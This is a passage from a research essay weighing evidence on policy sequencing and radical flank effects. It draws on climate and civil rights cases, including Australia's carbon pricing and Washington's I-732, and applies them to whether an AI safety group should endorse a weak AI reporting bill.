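*Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effect in public opinion. The researchers surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a referendum on a stricter climate law. Each participant rated several carbon tax packages, with randomly set tax levels, on a five-point scale. The researchers also asked participants whether existing policies that reward climate-friendly behavior had influenced them.

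Among people who reported no influence, average support fell from 3.04 for packages without a petrol tax to 2.66 for those with the highest tax, 0.56 francs a liter. Among people who reported some influence, it fell only from 3.16 to 3.09. The difference was largest among right-leaning voters, who usually oppose carbon taxes.

Montfort and colleagues call this evidence correlative, because they couldn't assign who benefited from earlier policies. People who like climate policy may be more willing to say it has influenced them, although the result for right-leaning voters makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

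Their second measure, the density of charging stations for electric cars, is less convincing. Support for the highest petrol tax was almost the same in places with many stations (2.89) and places with none (2.86). Support fell less in the places with many stations mainly because it was lower there to begin with.

Switzerland introduced its climate law in 2000 and had rewarded clean energy for years, yet 51.6% of voters rejected the stricter version in the referendum. In 2023, 59.1% approved a different law that relied on subsidies.

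### What separates the two outcomes

Crowding out seems most likely when people think the weak measure is enough. In the nudge experiment, a few sentences about the nudge's small effect removed the drop in support. Some companies have an interest in convincing people that a weak measure is enough. Chater (2023) argues that corporations opposed to systemic change have long promoted fixes aimed at individuals, presumably hoping that the public will see these fixes as a real alternative. An AI company could likewise support a reporting law and then tell legislators that the law already covers the danger.

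To lead to a stronger measure, a weak one also needs supporters who would gain from the stronger one. German solar companies made money when the target rose. An AI reporting law would create fewer such groups, perhaps a government office and some firms that test AI systems, and they might be content with more reporting. Meckling and colleagues warn that the beneficiaries of early policies can capture excessive profits and that countries can get locked into those policies. An AI testing industry could defend the reporting law against any replacement.

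A reporting law might do more to increase the government's capacity. If legislators reject binding limits because no agency can tell which systems are dangerous, the new office could remove that barrier, but it won't help much if they reject the limits because AI companies oppose them.

How easily later governments can tighten the measure also matters. Germany could do so by raising a percentage. The European Union at first gave power companies free emission permits, then made them buy permits at auction. A reporting law can be tightened in a similar way if it lets a regulator add duties as systems become more capable, but not if it fixes its duties in the statute and limits how strict state laws can be.

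### Endorsing while stating the shortfall

These findings favor calling a weak measure inadequate when endorsing it. With the added information, support for the carbon tax was about as high as among people who had decided on the tax before hearing of the nudge, and most participants still wanted the nudge. An advocate may therefore be able to get the weak measure without losing support for the strong one.

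The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one experiment with fewer than 200 people in each version, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 1 to 21 percentage points. Participants read the information just before they decided, and nobody contradicted it. A safety group's criticism of a reporting law would have to compete with praise from the law's sponsor, and many voters would hear only that the law had passed. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that different kinds of reform compete for limited public attention, which no disclaimer can fully prevent.

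The researchers also didn't compare endorsing with refusing. Participants heard about the shortfall from the experimenters, not from a group that had taken a side. A group that refuses to endorse can also point out the shortfall, and its refusal may make the criticism more noticeable than a caveat at the end of a supportive letter. But if the law will pass with or without the group's endorsement, refusing won't stop the law from reassuring people.

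For a pivotal group, the size of the effect matters more. In the earlier example, refusing the reporting law was the better choice only if the law cut the chance of binding limits by more than 16 percentage points. The nudge lowered support for the carbon tax by 8 to 19 points, but how much that lowers the tax's chance of passing depends partly on how much support it had to begin with. A policy with 80% support can lose 15 points and keep a large majority, while one that drops from 61% to 43% loses its majority.

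Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. A safety group could apply this by endorsing the reporting bill as a first step toward binding limits. Supporters would then know that the work isn't finished, but the endorsement would also confirm what industry lobbyists already tell legislators, that binding limits will follow the bill.

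## Field studies of radical groups in real movements

Short survey experiments can't reproduce a real movement, which lasts for years and provokes reactions from donors, journalists and opponents. Other researchers have therefore looked for radical flank effects in actual campaigns, using donations, news coverage, opinion polls and final outcomes.

The idea goes back to Jo Freeman's 1975 study of the US women's movement. Freeman applied the term "radical flank" to groups, such as lesbian and socialist feminists, whose goals differed from those of most other organizations in the movement. According to Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), she argued that these groups gave mainstream organizations, such as the National Organization for Women, more bargaining power by pushing for more than the moderates would.

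Chenoweth and Schock point out that researchers have also called groups radical for refusing to compromise, whatever their demands or tactics. A safety group that won't endorse the reporting bill is radical in that sense, but most of the field evidence is about tactics.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984. Many people believed that Black radicals had provoked a white backlash that hurt moderate civil rights groups. To test this, Haines tracked the money that seven organizations received between 1952 and 1970 from outside supporters such as churches, unions, foundations and companies. He ranked the organizations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical.

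The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and income for the movement as a whole grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), the two most radical groups in the ranking. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more willing to fund the moderates. In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's 1988 book, Morgan (1990) objects that 46% of the outside income in Haines's data is estimated or missing.

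Even with perfect data, the moderates' income might have risen for reasons unrelated to a radical flank. The Ford Foundation, then the largest in the world, increased its grants relating to African Americans from 2.5% of its domestic program spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. By then, it was giving the National Urban League just over $4 million a year. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes several causes. Christopher Edley, the foundation's first Black program officer, argued in 1965 that it should help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice. In 1966 the foundation got a new president, McGeorge Bundy, who called equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. Ford also preferred established organizations in every field it funded.

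The same archives partly support Haines. As riots peaked in 1967 and the Black Power movement made new demands, uneasy Ford staff tried to strengthen the moderates to temper the extremes. This is better evidence than a rise in income because it concerns the donors' motives. But Bundy had already announced the new policy in August 1966, so the events of 1967 can explain only part of the increase.

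More money for moderates may also not help the movement get what it wants. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis found that an earlier funder shifted the NAACP's attention from lynching to education. If a safety group's refusal sent donors to milder groups, those donors might likewise choose what the groups worked on.

Haines also thought that officials passed laws meeting moderate demands because they feared the radical ones. In 1964 and 1965, in the middle of a racial crisis, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act and two major laws on poverty and education. These laws met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. Malcolm X had hoped for a similar effect, saying in 1965 that he had come to Selma to make Martin Luther King's job easier by showing white people the alternative. The argument is weaker for the Black Panthers, whom Haines also credited,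 because they formed in 1966, after all four laws had passed.

### Bill McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) studied a radical demand, so their work is closer to the case of a group that holds out for binding limits. In 2012 the environmentalist Bill McKibben and his organization, 350.org, began urging universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. Other campaigners had argued for limits on carbon without blaming a particular industry, but McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One". By September 2017, 749 institutions with about $5.53 trillion in investments had joined the campaign (Roberts, 2017, *The McKibben effect*), but it had done little financial damage to the large fossil fuel companies.

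To find out whether the campaign had changed the wider debate, the researchers used software to analyze about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers published between 2011 and 2015. They mapped the people and issues in the debate as a network and measured how central each one was. An issue is usually central in such a network if articles connect it with other prominent issues. The researchers then checked when McKibben and divestment became more central, whether the idea of divestment spread beyond the activists, and what happened to other issues.

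Until mid-2012, liberal and conservative issues were about equally central to the climate change debate, and divestment was peripheral. Divestment and the liberal issues then rose together into 2013. Both slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed above their starting levels. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that scores for liberal issues rose by 97% on average, and the score for a carbon tax by 134%.

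In an article for The Conversation, Schifeling and Hoffman suggest how a moral attack on an industry could have this effect. McKibben argued that companies could not safely burn most of the fuel they owned. Financial writers turned this into a warning about "stranded assets", meaning reserves that might lose their value. The idea appeared in *The Economist*, *Fortune* and Bloomberg, and investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England adopted it. Naomi Klein's 2014 book attacking capitalism had much less influence on the debate, perhaps because business readers had no such way to restate its message. A demand for binding limits on AI might spread more easily if insurers could treat it as a question about risk.

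The study has no comparison group, and other events could have caused the same shift. Hurricane Sandy struck the northeastern United States in October 2012, and President Obama announced a plan to cut carbon pollution in June 2013. Severe weather and carbon pollution were among the issues that became more central. The hurricane may also have helped McKibben recruit students, in which case it caused both divestment and the liberal issues to rise.

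A higher score also doesn't mean that more people agreed. A newspaper that attacked the carbon tax would still have helped make it prominent, and Congress passed no carbon tax in those years. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual because conservatives mostly denied the problem, so any policy response counted as liberal. In a country where both sides already accept the need for some policy, a radical demand can't move the argument from whether to act to how.

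McKibben could also demand divestment without rejecting the milder policy, a carbon tax, because a university could sell its shares while Congress debated the tax. A safety group could similarly campaign for binding limits and endorse the reporting bill. The study supports making a radical demand in public, but it is not evidence for refusing to endorse a weaker proposal.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

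Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned nationally representative surveys from the polling company YouGov, which questioned 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again within about ten days after the protests ended. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2024.

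The share of respondents who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. For each point that a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil increased, their support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise by 0.09 points and their identification with it by 0.14 points. Both associations were unlikely to be due to chance.

Even if the association is causal, the effect on the whole population would have been tiny. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, partly because 87% of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade. That rise would have increased average support for Friends of the Earth by about 0.02 points. Support rose by 0.06 points, so most of the increase had some other cause.

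A likely cause is COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which ran from November 6 to 18. Without a control group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, the researchers couldn't directly separate the effects of the protests from those of the summit. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have learned more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit, and might have come to like Friends of the Earth because of the summit.

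Social Change Lab replies that this person should also have become more supportive of climate policy, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policy. If anything, the association was slightly negative. The reply is partly convincing, although coverage of a summit could improve the image of a familiar charity without changing views on particular policies. One of the researchers later wrote in Big Issue that awareness of a protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth, which is a stronger claim than the study's design supports. The first survey may also have encouraged people to compare the two groups, as the experimenters' articles did.

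The protests may have had opposite effects on people who identified with Friends of the Earth and people who didn't. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policy in the first group and less in the second. This pattern was clear in people's overall levels of awareness and support, but the changes over the two weeks were too uncertain to confirm it.

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

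Just Stop Oil kept protesting until March 2025, when it announced that it would stop because it had won its demand. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) studied the whole campaign and found that it had no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or oil licences, and that only 16% of the public had a favorable view of the group.

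The campaign brought the issue into the news. Newspapers published 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, after a wave of protests at sporting and cultural events. But support for a ban on new licences fell over the same summer. In May more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Berglund and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Conservative government, which defended new licences on grounds of energy security. By February 2025, opinion had returned to about where it began.

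Few people learned what Just Stop Oil wanted. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 respondents had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The *Guardian*, though sympathetic, stated the demand clearly in only two of the 34 articles that mentioned the group in June 2023, down from 19 of 27 in April 2022. By then journalists were mostly writing about the disruption and how to stop it. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Meyer and colleagues found that German newspapers usually discussed the aims of Fridays for Future, which is known for school strikes, but focused on extremism and crime when they covered Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads.

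A safety group that explains its refusal in a press release will probably get far less coverage than a group that blocks a road. But a larger share of that coverage should be about the bill, because there is no roadblock to distract reporters from the group's reasons.

Opponents also used Just Stop Oil against moderates. The Labour Party, then in opposition, had its own policy of banning new licences, and the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson and colleagues had warned that such attacks could weaken or reverse the benefit of a radical flank. Labour won the 2024 election anyway, though the attack may have lost it some votes.

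### Whether the campaigns won

Donations, headlines and popularity matter to a movement mainly as ways of getting what it wants. Chenoweth and Schock criticize Haines for confusing these means with success, which they measure directly. They examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. During 48 of them, an armed group was also fighting in the same country. Of those, 22 succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the other 58 (60%).

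The difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 33 percentage points lower with an armed flank to 4 points higher, so serious harm is possible but a large benefit is unlikely. Campaigns did worst when the armed group came from within their own movement (41%). There was no clear effect after adjusting for the country's level of democracy, population and military capacity either, but Chenoweth and Schock consider their sample too small for much confidence.

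They also found that campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one, after adjusting for population. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so violence may have hurt these movements by keeping people at home. But activists could also have taken up arms because too few people were joining their marches.

All of these campaigns had radical goals, so comparing them can't show whether radical demands help moderate ones. William Gamson's earlier work is a little closer to ordinary politics. He studied a random sample of 53 groups that challenged American authorities between 1800 and 1945, and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when there was a more militant group on the same side.

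Omar Wasow's research on the 1960s and 1970s complicates Haines's findings. Using data from thousands of US counties, he found that people living near violent protests voted more for Republicans, while people in places with more nonviolent protest voted more for Democrats. Riots may therefore have brought moderate groups money but reduced votes for their political allies. Both are possible because a foundation that fears disorder can fund the Urban League, while a voter who fears it can choose a candidate promising law and order.

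How much discretion the decision-maker has also seems to matter. Grandy and Hiatt, in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, studied opposition to US hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. They found that a radical flank hurt the companies when regulators had wide discretion, but helped them when the rules left regulators little choice. Legislators writing an AI law have a great deal of discretion, which is somewhat encouraging for a radical group, though licensing a power plant is very different from passing an act of Congress.

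### How the field results compare with the experiments

The field studies measure different things, and their results can't simply be added together.

| Field study | Radical element | What the researchers measured | Result | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haines | Militant groups and riots | Outside income of moderate groups | Rose | New laws, new leaders at foundations |
| Schifeling and Hoffman | Demand for divestment | Prominence of milder policies in newspapers | Rose | Hurricane Sandy, Obama's climate plan |
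| Ostarek and colleagues | Motorway blockade | Public support for Friends of the Earth | Rose very slightly | COP27 |
| Chenoweth and Schock | Armed groups | Whether nonviolent campaigns won | No clear effect | Weak campaigns may turn to violence |

The field and laboratory results on disruptive tactics are fairly consistent. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics slightly raised support for moderate groups, and the motorway survey suggests an even smaller gain. In both settings, radical tactics hurt the groups that used them. Invented groups lost support when they became more radical, Just Stop Oil was deeply unpopular, and SNCC and CORE lost income.

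Experiments and field studies differ more on the effects of violence. In the British experiment by Dasch and colleagues, a violent group raised support for its peaceful rival. Outside the laboratory, armed flanks didn't help campaigns win, and a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that violence makes a negative effect more likely, according to a University of Hamburg summary. One reason may be that participants in an experiment can easily tell the peaceful group from the violent one. In real movements, governments can arrest members of both, and supporters may stay away from a march for fear of getting hurt.

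Chamberlain and Madsen also found that many studies report positive effects and few report no change. Journals tend to prefer clear results to null ones, so published studies may exaggerate how often radical flanks make a difference.

The studies disagree most about the effect of radical demands. Simpson and colleagues found no clear gain for a moderate group when another group made radical demands, while Schifeling and Hoffman found a large rise in coverage of moderate policies. Both results could be correct. Newspapers might write much more about a carbon tax without making readers like its supporters any better. Coverage of oil licences, for example, grew while support for a ban fell. A demand may also need years of repetition, and some financial writers to restate it, before it has an effect. Alternatively, the hurricane may explain most of the rise in coverage.

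Extra coverage could still be worth having for a safety group without a deciding vote, since its endorsement matters so little. The McKibben study makes it somewhat more plausible that publicly demanding binding limits would make them more likely later, but the group could probably get much of the coverage by campaigning for those limits while endorsing the bill.

A refusal may help if it lets moderates show how they differ from the radicals. McCammon and colleagues found this in the Texas women's movement, where open conflict let moderate factions distance themselves from radical ones and appeal to politicians. Deana Rohlinger's work on the anti-abortion movement suggests that moderate organizations can benefit from the extreme rhetoric of uncompromising groups, but must distance themselves if those groups turn to violence. Each finding comes from a single movement, but they are the closest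 field evidence on a peaceful refusal, and in both cases the moderates benefited.

Repeating the motorway survey with an AI group would be difficult. Just Stop Oil was already famous when it blocked the M25, and a protest by a few hundred people against AI companies might not change national awareness enough for a survey of 1,400 people to detect its effects. News coverage would be easier to study. Researchers could check whether newspapers write more about reporting rules after campaigners demand a pause, and compare countries where the campaigners are active with countries where they aren't. A major AI accident would be reported in both sets of countries, so the comparison would help separate its effect from the campaign's.

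## Climate policy: carbon pricing in Australia and Washington State

In two disputes over carbon pricing, advocates of strong climate policy turned down a specific weaker measure, which makes these cases closer to the safety group's choice than most of the field studies are. A carbon price makes companies pay for the greenhouse gases they emit. A government can tax each ton, or it can limit total emissions and let companies trade permits within the limit, which is called cap and trade. Australia and Washington State each later adopted a carbon price that most of the refusers preferred to the one they had turned down. Australia's lasted two years, and Washington's is still in force.

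### The scheme the Greens rejected

Kevin Rudd's Labor Party won Australia's 2007 election after promising cap and trade. In December 2008 his government published its design for the Carbon Pollution Reduction Scheme, which would have covered about a thousand companies. The scheme aimed to cut emissions to 5% below their 2000 level by 2020, or up to 15% below if other major emitters also acted. The UN's climate panel had suggested that developed countries needed cuts of 25% to 40% from 1990 levels. The government planned to give a quarter to a third of the permits free to industries with foreign competitors, such as aluminum and steel, and that share would rise to about 45% by 2020. Coal-fired power stations would get free permits too.

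The Greens, a small party with five senators, objected to the scheme in their minority report to a 2009 Senate inquiry. They argued that its targets were too weak, that its compensation protected polluters' profits, and that Parliament would take too long to correct these errors. They also predicted that the scheme would undermine public support for further cuts (crowding out), and objected that companies could buy unlimited foreign permits instead of cutting emissions at home.

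Some scientists agreed with much of this. Science Media Centre's *Australian Senate knocks back carbon reduction plan* quotes Barry Brook, a climate scientist who thought the targets fell far short of what the science required and that the scheme would do little to restructure the energy industry. He was also disappointed that no party seemed to have a better plan.

Environmental groups disagreed about whether to support the scheme. Campaigners from 140 groups met at a national summit and agreed to fight it. In May 2009 the government delayed the scheme's start, offered industry more help, and added a 25% target that would apply if the world reached a strong climate agreement. Some environmental groups then decided that the scheme, though weak, was worth supporting, but the Greens did not.

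### Whether the Greens' votes were pivotal

Labor held 32 of the Senate's 76 seats and needed 39 votes for a majority of the full chamber. With the Greens, it would have had only 37. For the other two, it needed either the Liberals, Australia's main conservative party, or both an independent and a senator who doubted that humans were warming the planet. The Liberals had enough votes to pass the bill with Labor alone, and their leader, Malcolm Turnbull, supported carbon trading. Labor therefore negotiated with him, and the bill moved further from what the Greens wanted. In November 2009, Turnbull won billions of dollars more in compensation for industry.

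Many Liberals hated the deal. On December 1 the party voted 42 to 41 to replace Turnbull with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. The Senate voted on the bill the next day. Only two Liberals, Sue Boyce and Judith Troeth, defied Abbott to support it, according to Sustainability Matters' *ETS defeated* (2009).

| Senate vote on the scheme | For | Against | Result if all five Greens had voted yes |
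|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 30 | 42 | Fails, 35 to 37 |
| December 2009 | 33 | 41 | Passes, 38 to 36 |

The Greens' refusal made no difference in August. In December their votes would have passed the bill if Boyce and Troeth had still supported it, which isn't certain. The two senators crossed the floor when the bill was going to fail anyway. If the Greens had announced their support, Boyce and Troeth would have been helping Labor pass its most important law a day after their own party chose a leader to stop it, and their colleagues would have pressed them much harder to vote no.

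Even so, the Greens had little prospect of getting a stronger scheme through that Senate, though they could have passed the weak one. Labor and the Greens were two votes short without Boyce and Troeth, who voted for a version that their own party had negotiated and probably wouldn't have voted for deeper cuts or less compensation.

They also had almost no time to reconsider. For most of the year their votes couldn't change the result, so opposing the scheme had no downside and kept their position clear. When their votes suddenly mattered, they had been telling their supporters for months that the scheme was worse than useless.

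### The law they negotiated in 2011

The Senate had rejected the bill twice, so Rudd could have dissolved both chambers and called an election on it, but he did not. In January 2010 the Greens proposed a temporary fixed carbon price instead, which Labor did not adopt. In April Rudd postponed his own scheme until after 2012, and in June Labor replaced him with Julia Gillard.

The election that August left no party with a majority in the lower house. To stay in office, Gillard needed the support of the Greens' one member there and several independents. The Greens had also won enough seats to hold the balance of power in the Senate from July 2011, as Hawker Britton's *2010 Climate Change Brief* (2010) noted. They could then block Labor's bills whenever the Liberals also opposed them, and Abbott would not negotiate over a carbon price. Labor designed one with the Greens and the independents,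 and Parliament passed it in November 2011, 23 months after the Greens had voted down the first scheme.

| | Scheme rejected in 2009 | Law passed in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2020, compared with 2000 | 5% cut, more if other countries acted | The same |
| Target for 2050, compared with 2000 | 60% cut | 80% cut |
| Starting price per ton | A$10 for one year | A$23, rising for three years |
| Use of foreign permits | Unlimited | None at first, then up to half of a company's obligation |
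| Start | July 2011 (planned) | July 2012 |
| End | Never began | July 2014 |

The 2011 law was clearly stronger, but it left the minimum target for 2020, the Greens' first complaint, at 5%. It also kept generous free permits for industries with foreign competitors. The main gains were the higher starting price, the limit on foreign permits and three new public bodies, one to advise on future caps and two to fund renewable energy.

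Emissions from the companies covered by the carbon price fell by about 7% when it began, though other causes may account for some of the drop. Companies made few large investments in cutting emissions, partly because Abbott had promised to abolish the price. He won the 2013 election by a wide margin. According to News Sniffer's *Carbon tax repealed* (2014), a copy of a news timeline, the Senate rejected the repeal in March 2014, before the members elected in 2013 had taken their seats. The new Senate rejected it again on July 10 and passed it a week later. Australia thus became the first country to undo climate action it had written into law, according to Talberg, Hui and Loynes's *Australian climate change policy to 2015* (2016).

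The two funding bodies survived and, by the Greens' own count, have directed more than A$20 billion into over 600 energy projects. The parts of the package that gave companies money outlasted the part that charged them, as one would expect from the research on policy sequencing.

### Labor's reading and the Greens' reading

On the day of the December vote, Anthony Albanese, then a Labor minister and now prime minister, blamed the defeat on a coalition of Greens and conservatives (Albanese 2009, *Greens Join Sceptics To Stop Action On Climate Change*). Labor politicians have since argued that Australia lost a decade of climate policy because of the Greens' refusal.

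The refusal delayed the start of a carbon price by only a year, from July 2011 to July 2012. Most of the lost decade came after the 2011 law was repealed in 2014. Labor's argument therefore holds only if the 2009 scheme would have survived.

The earlier scheme might have survived. By the 2013 election, it would have been running for more than two years, compared with 14 months for the 2011 law, and companies would have had more time to adjust. Both major parties had promised carbon trading in 2007, and Turnbull's team had negotiated the final text. Before the 2010 election, however, Gillard had said there would be no carbon tax under a government she led, so Abbott could attack the 2011 law as a broken promise as well as a carbon price.

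But Abbott became leader by opposing the 2009 scheme, and he could have campaigned in 2010 on repealing it. If he had won, the scheme might never have started. Labor's account also leaves out Rudd's decisions to negotiate only with the Liberals and then to postpone the scheme rather than call an election.

The Australian Greens' *The Greens and CPRS* argues that the CPRS "would have locked in failure". It cites Treasury modeling in which emissions would not have fallen for 25 years. This presumably refers to emissions inside Australia, since companies could have met their obligations with permits from abroad. The Greens also say that any later attempt to strengthen the scheme would have entitled polluters to billions of dollars in compensation.

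That last claim partly supports Labor. If tightening the scheme would have been so expensive, abolishing it might have been too, which would have made repeal harder for Abbott. The scheme would then have been difficult to change in either direction, as in the bargaining models where a law survives because its supporters and opponents block each other.

The Greens can credit their refusal for the 2011 law only if it also helped to create the conditions for that law. It may have, because Rudd's retreat from his scheme damaged him, and his fall led to the close election that gave the Greens their leverage. But nobody in December 2009 could have planned on a hung parliament. If Labor or the Liberals had won outright in 2010, the Greens might have ended up with no carbon price at all. The Greens describe the negotiations as coming "just months later", which is true of the first talks but makes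 the law sound more certain than it was.

The threshold formula leaves out how long each law would have lasted, which matters more here than how strong it was. If the 2009 scheme had run from July 2011 until Australia next strengthened its policy in July 2023, it would have lasted 12 years. The 2011 law lasted only two, so it would have needed to do six times as much good per year to match the scheme. If Abbott had repealed the 2009 scheme in July 2014 anyway, it would have lasted three years, and the 2011 law would have needed to do only one and a half times as much good per year. A higher starting price and tighter rules on foreign permits could plausibly make a law one and a half times as good per year, but not six times.

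### Bargaining first and then voting yes

In 2023 the Greens faced a similar choice and accepted the weaker proposal. Labor, back in power under Albanese, wanted to strengthen the Safeguard Mechanism, the previous government's emissions limits for Australia's largest industrial sites. Those limits had been too loose to have much effect. Labor proposed lowering them by 4.9% a year until 2030 and making sites that exceeded them buy credits.

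The Greens had published their terms well before. They ended their account of the 2009 vote by calling for an immediate freeze on all new coal, oil and gas projects, which they described as their first demand. Labor refused to ban new projects. In March 2023 the Greens settled for a legal cap on total emissions from the covered sites and tougher requirements for new gas fields, and then voted for the bill.

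Unlike in 2009, Labor could not get a majority without the Greens. The Liberals opposed the bill, so Labor needed all 11 Greens senators and two others. The Greens were also bargaining before the text was final, while in December 2009 they had to vote on a text that Labor had agreed with someone else. And they were willing to give up their main demand. Labor had spent years blaming them for the failure in 2009, and the prospect of another decade of blame may have made them less willing to refuse again.

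The deal is some evidence that a pivotal group can improve a weak bill by withholding its votes, though Labor might have offered a cap anyway. It has not settled the argument within the Greens. In September 2026 their leader, Larissa Waters, said the party would vote with the government to allow a new method for producing carbon credits. Three of her senators voted to block it, according to The Point's *A neoliberal response to a crisis caused by neoliberalism* (2026).

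### A carbon tax without its natural allies

The dispute in Washington State was between two parts of the climate movement. Carbon Washington, a small group founded by the economist Yoram Bauman, collected about 350,000 signatures to put Initiative 732, a carbon tax, on the 2016 ballot. The tax would have started at $15 a ton, risen to $25 after six months and then climbed gradually to $100. The state would have returned the money by cutting its sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, nearly eliminating a tax on manufacturers and paying rebates to low-income households. Bauman hoped this revenue-neutral design, which left total taxes about the same, would appeal to conservatives.

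The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a much larger coalition of environmental, labor and social justice groups, wanted to spend the money on clean energy and on the communities most harmed by pollution. It had announced its own initiative for 2016. Near the end of 2015 the two sides almost agreed on a joint measure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Climate change regulation starts to take shape in Washington State* (2016), but the talks collapsed and Carbon Washington went ahead. The Alliance then dropped its initiative because its polling suggested that two carbon measures on one ballot would not succeed.

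The groups in the Alliance responded to I-732 in different ways:

- The Washington State Labor Council voted to oppose it.
- Sierra Club (2016) adopted a position called "Do Not Support" and explicitly distinguished it from both "Neutral" and "Oppose".
- Climate Solutions' *Why we cannot support Initiative 732, but will not actively oppose it* took much the same position, and promised to help fix the measure's flaws if it passed.

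The state Democratic Party, which did not belong to the Alliance, opposed I-732. The Audubon Society campaigned for it, and at least two dozen elected officials supported it. Only three of those officials were Republicans, according to EPIC's *Soren Anderson, Michigan State University* (2017), so the design put off many progressives but won over few conservative politicians.

### Reasons for refusing I-732

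*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) gives four main reasons for the refusal. The refusers feared the tax cuts would cost the state more than the carbon tax raised. They wanted to spend the revenue on their own priorities and believed such a plan polled better. They also felt that Bauman had left their communities out of the drafting.

The first concern was reasonable but fixable. The state's revenue department estimated a loss of $914 million from 2017 to 2021. Carbon Washington disputed that figure, and the Sightline Institute, an environmental think tank, put the loss at nearly $80 million a year. Legislators could have amended the law immediately with a two-thirds majority, or after two years with a simple majority. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that more than two thirds of the shortfall the department projected would have come after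 those two years.

Labor leaders argued that amending I-732 later was not good enough. An article in The Stand (2016), the Labor Council's news site, told members that "we have to get climate policy right the first time". This position is the opposite of policy sequencing, and it makes sense if a flawed first law would discredit the idea or use up the public's willingness to pay. The article didn't show that I-732 would do either.

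The complaint about drafting would have been harder to fix with an amendment. Bauman had told *The New York Times* that the left wanted to tie everything to bigger government and was willing to use race and class as political weapons. The Labor Council quoted those remarks when it announced its opposition. A sponsor who wants endorsements from groups that care about who writes a law should probably avoid making such remarks about them.

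### Whether endorsements would have saved it

I-732 lost with 40.75% of the vote. To pass it, supporters needed to win over a little more than 9% of everyone who voted on it.

There is some evidence that the refusals caused the defeat. According to Rhodes House, a poll before the election had I-732 behind by only 34% to 37%, with 30% undecided. Many voters could therefore still have followed a trusted group's advice. According to Naked Capitalism (2018), 67% of respondents in a poll after the vote wanted action on climate change, but almost 30% considered the tax "too flawed" and wanted to wait for a better measure. Assuming all of that group voted no, I-732 would have passed if about a third of them had voted yes instead.

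The Alliance's preferred measure also lost, two years later. After a carbon tax bill failed in the legislature in March 2018, the Alliance filed Initiative 1631, which would have charged a fee of $15 a ton from 2020 and spent 95% of the money on environmental projects. Carbon Washington endorsed it, although most of the Alliance had refused to endorse I-732. The initiative won 43.44% of the vote, less than three points more than I-732.

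| Year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | I-732, revenue-neutral carbon tax | 40.8% yes |
| 2018 | I-1631, carbon fee spent on green projects | 43.4% yes |
| 2021 | Climate Commitment Act, cap and trade | Passed the House 54 to 43 and the Senate 27 to 22 |
| 2024 | I-2117, repeal of the 2021 act | 38.0% yes |

Anderson and colleagues compared how 6,038 precincts voted on I-732 in 2016 and I-1631 in 2018. I-1631 did 3.3 points better in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. The Alliance was therefore right that progressives preferred to spend the money, but it greatly overestimated how many votes this would add. If a united movement and a more popular design together added three points, I-732 would have lost even with every endorsement the Alliance could offer.

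Differences in campaign spending make this comparison less certain. Opponents of I-732 spent $1.4 million, less than half of what its supporters spent, and their largest listed contribution came from an aluminum company. In 2018 opponents spent $31.6 million, including more than $13 million from BP, while supporters spent $16.4 million. A united campaign in 2016 might have gained more than three points against such poorly funded opposition. But oil companies might have spent far more in 2016 if they had thought I-732 could win.

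These figures don't fit the Alliance's account of the defeat. The day after the election, in The Stand's *I-732 loss shows urgent need for coalition effort on climate* (2016), it argued that the fossil fuel industry could easily defeat climate measures that lacked a broad coalition. But the industry had spent little against I-732, and when it did spend heavily, it defeated a measure that had a broad coalition.

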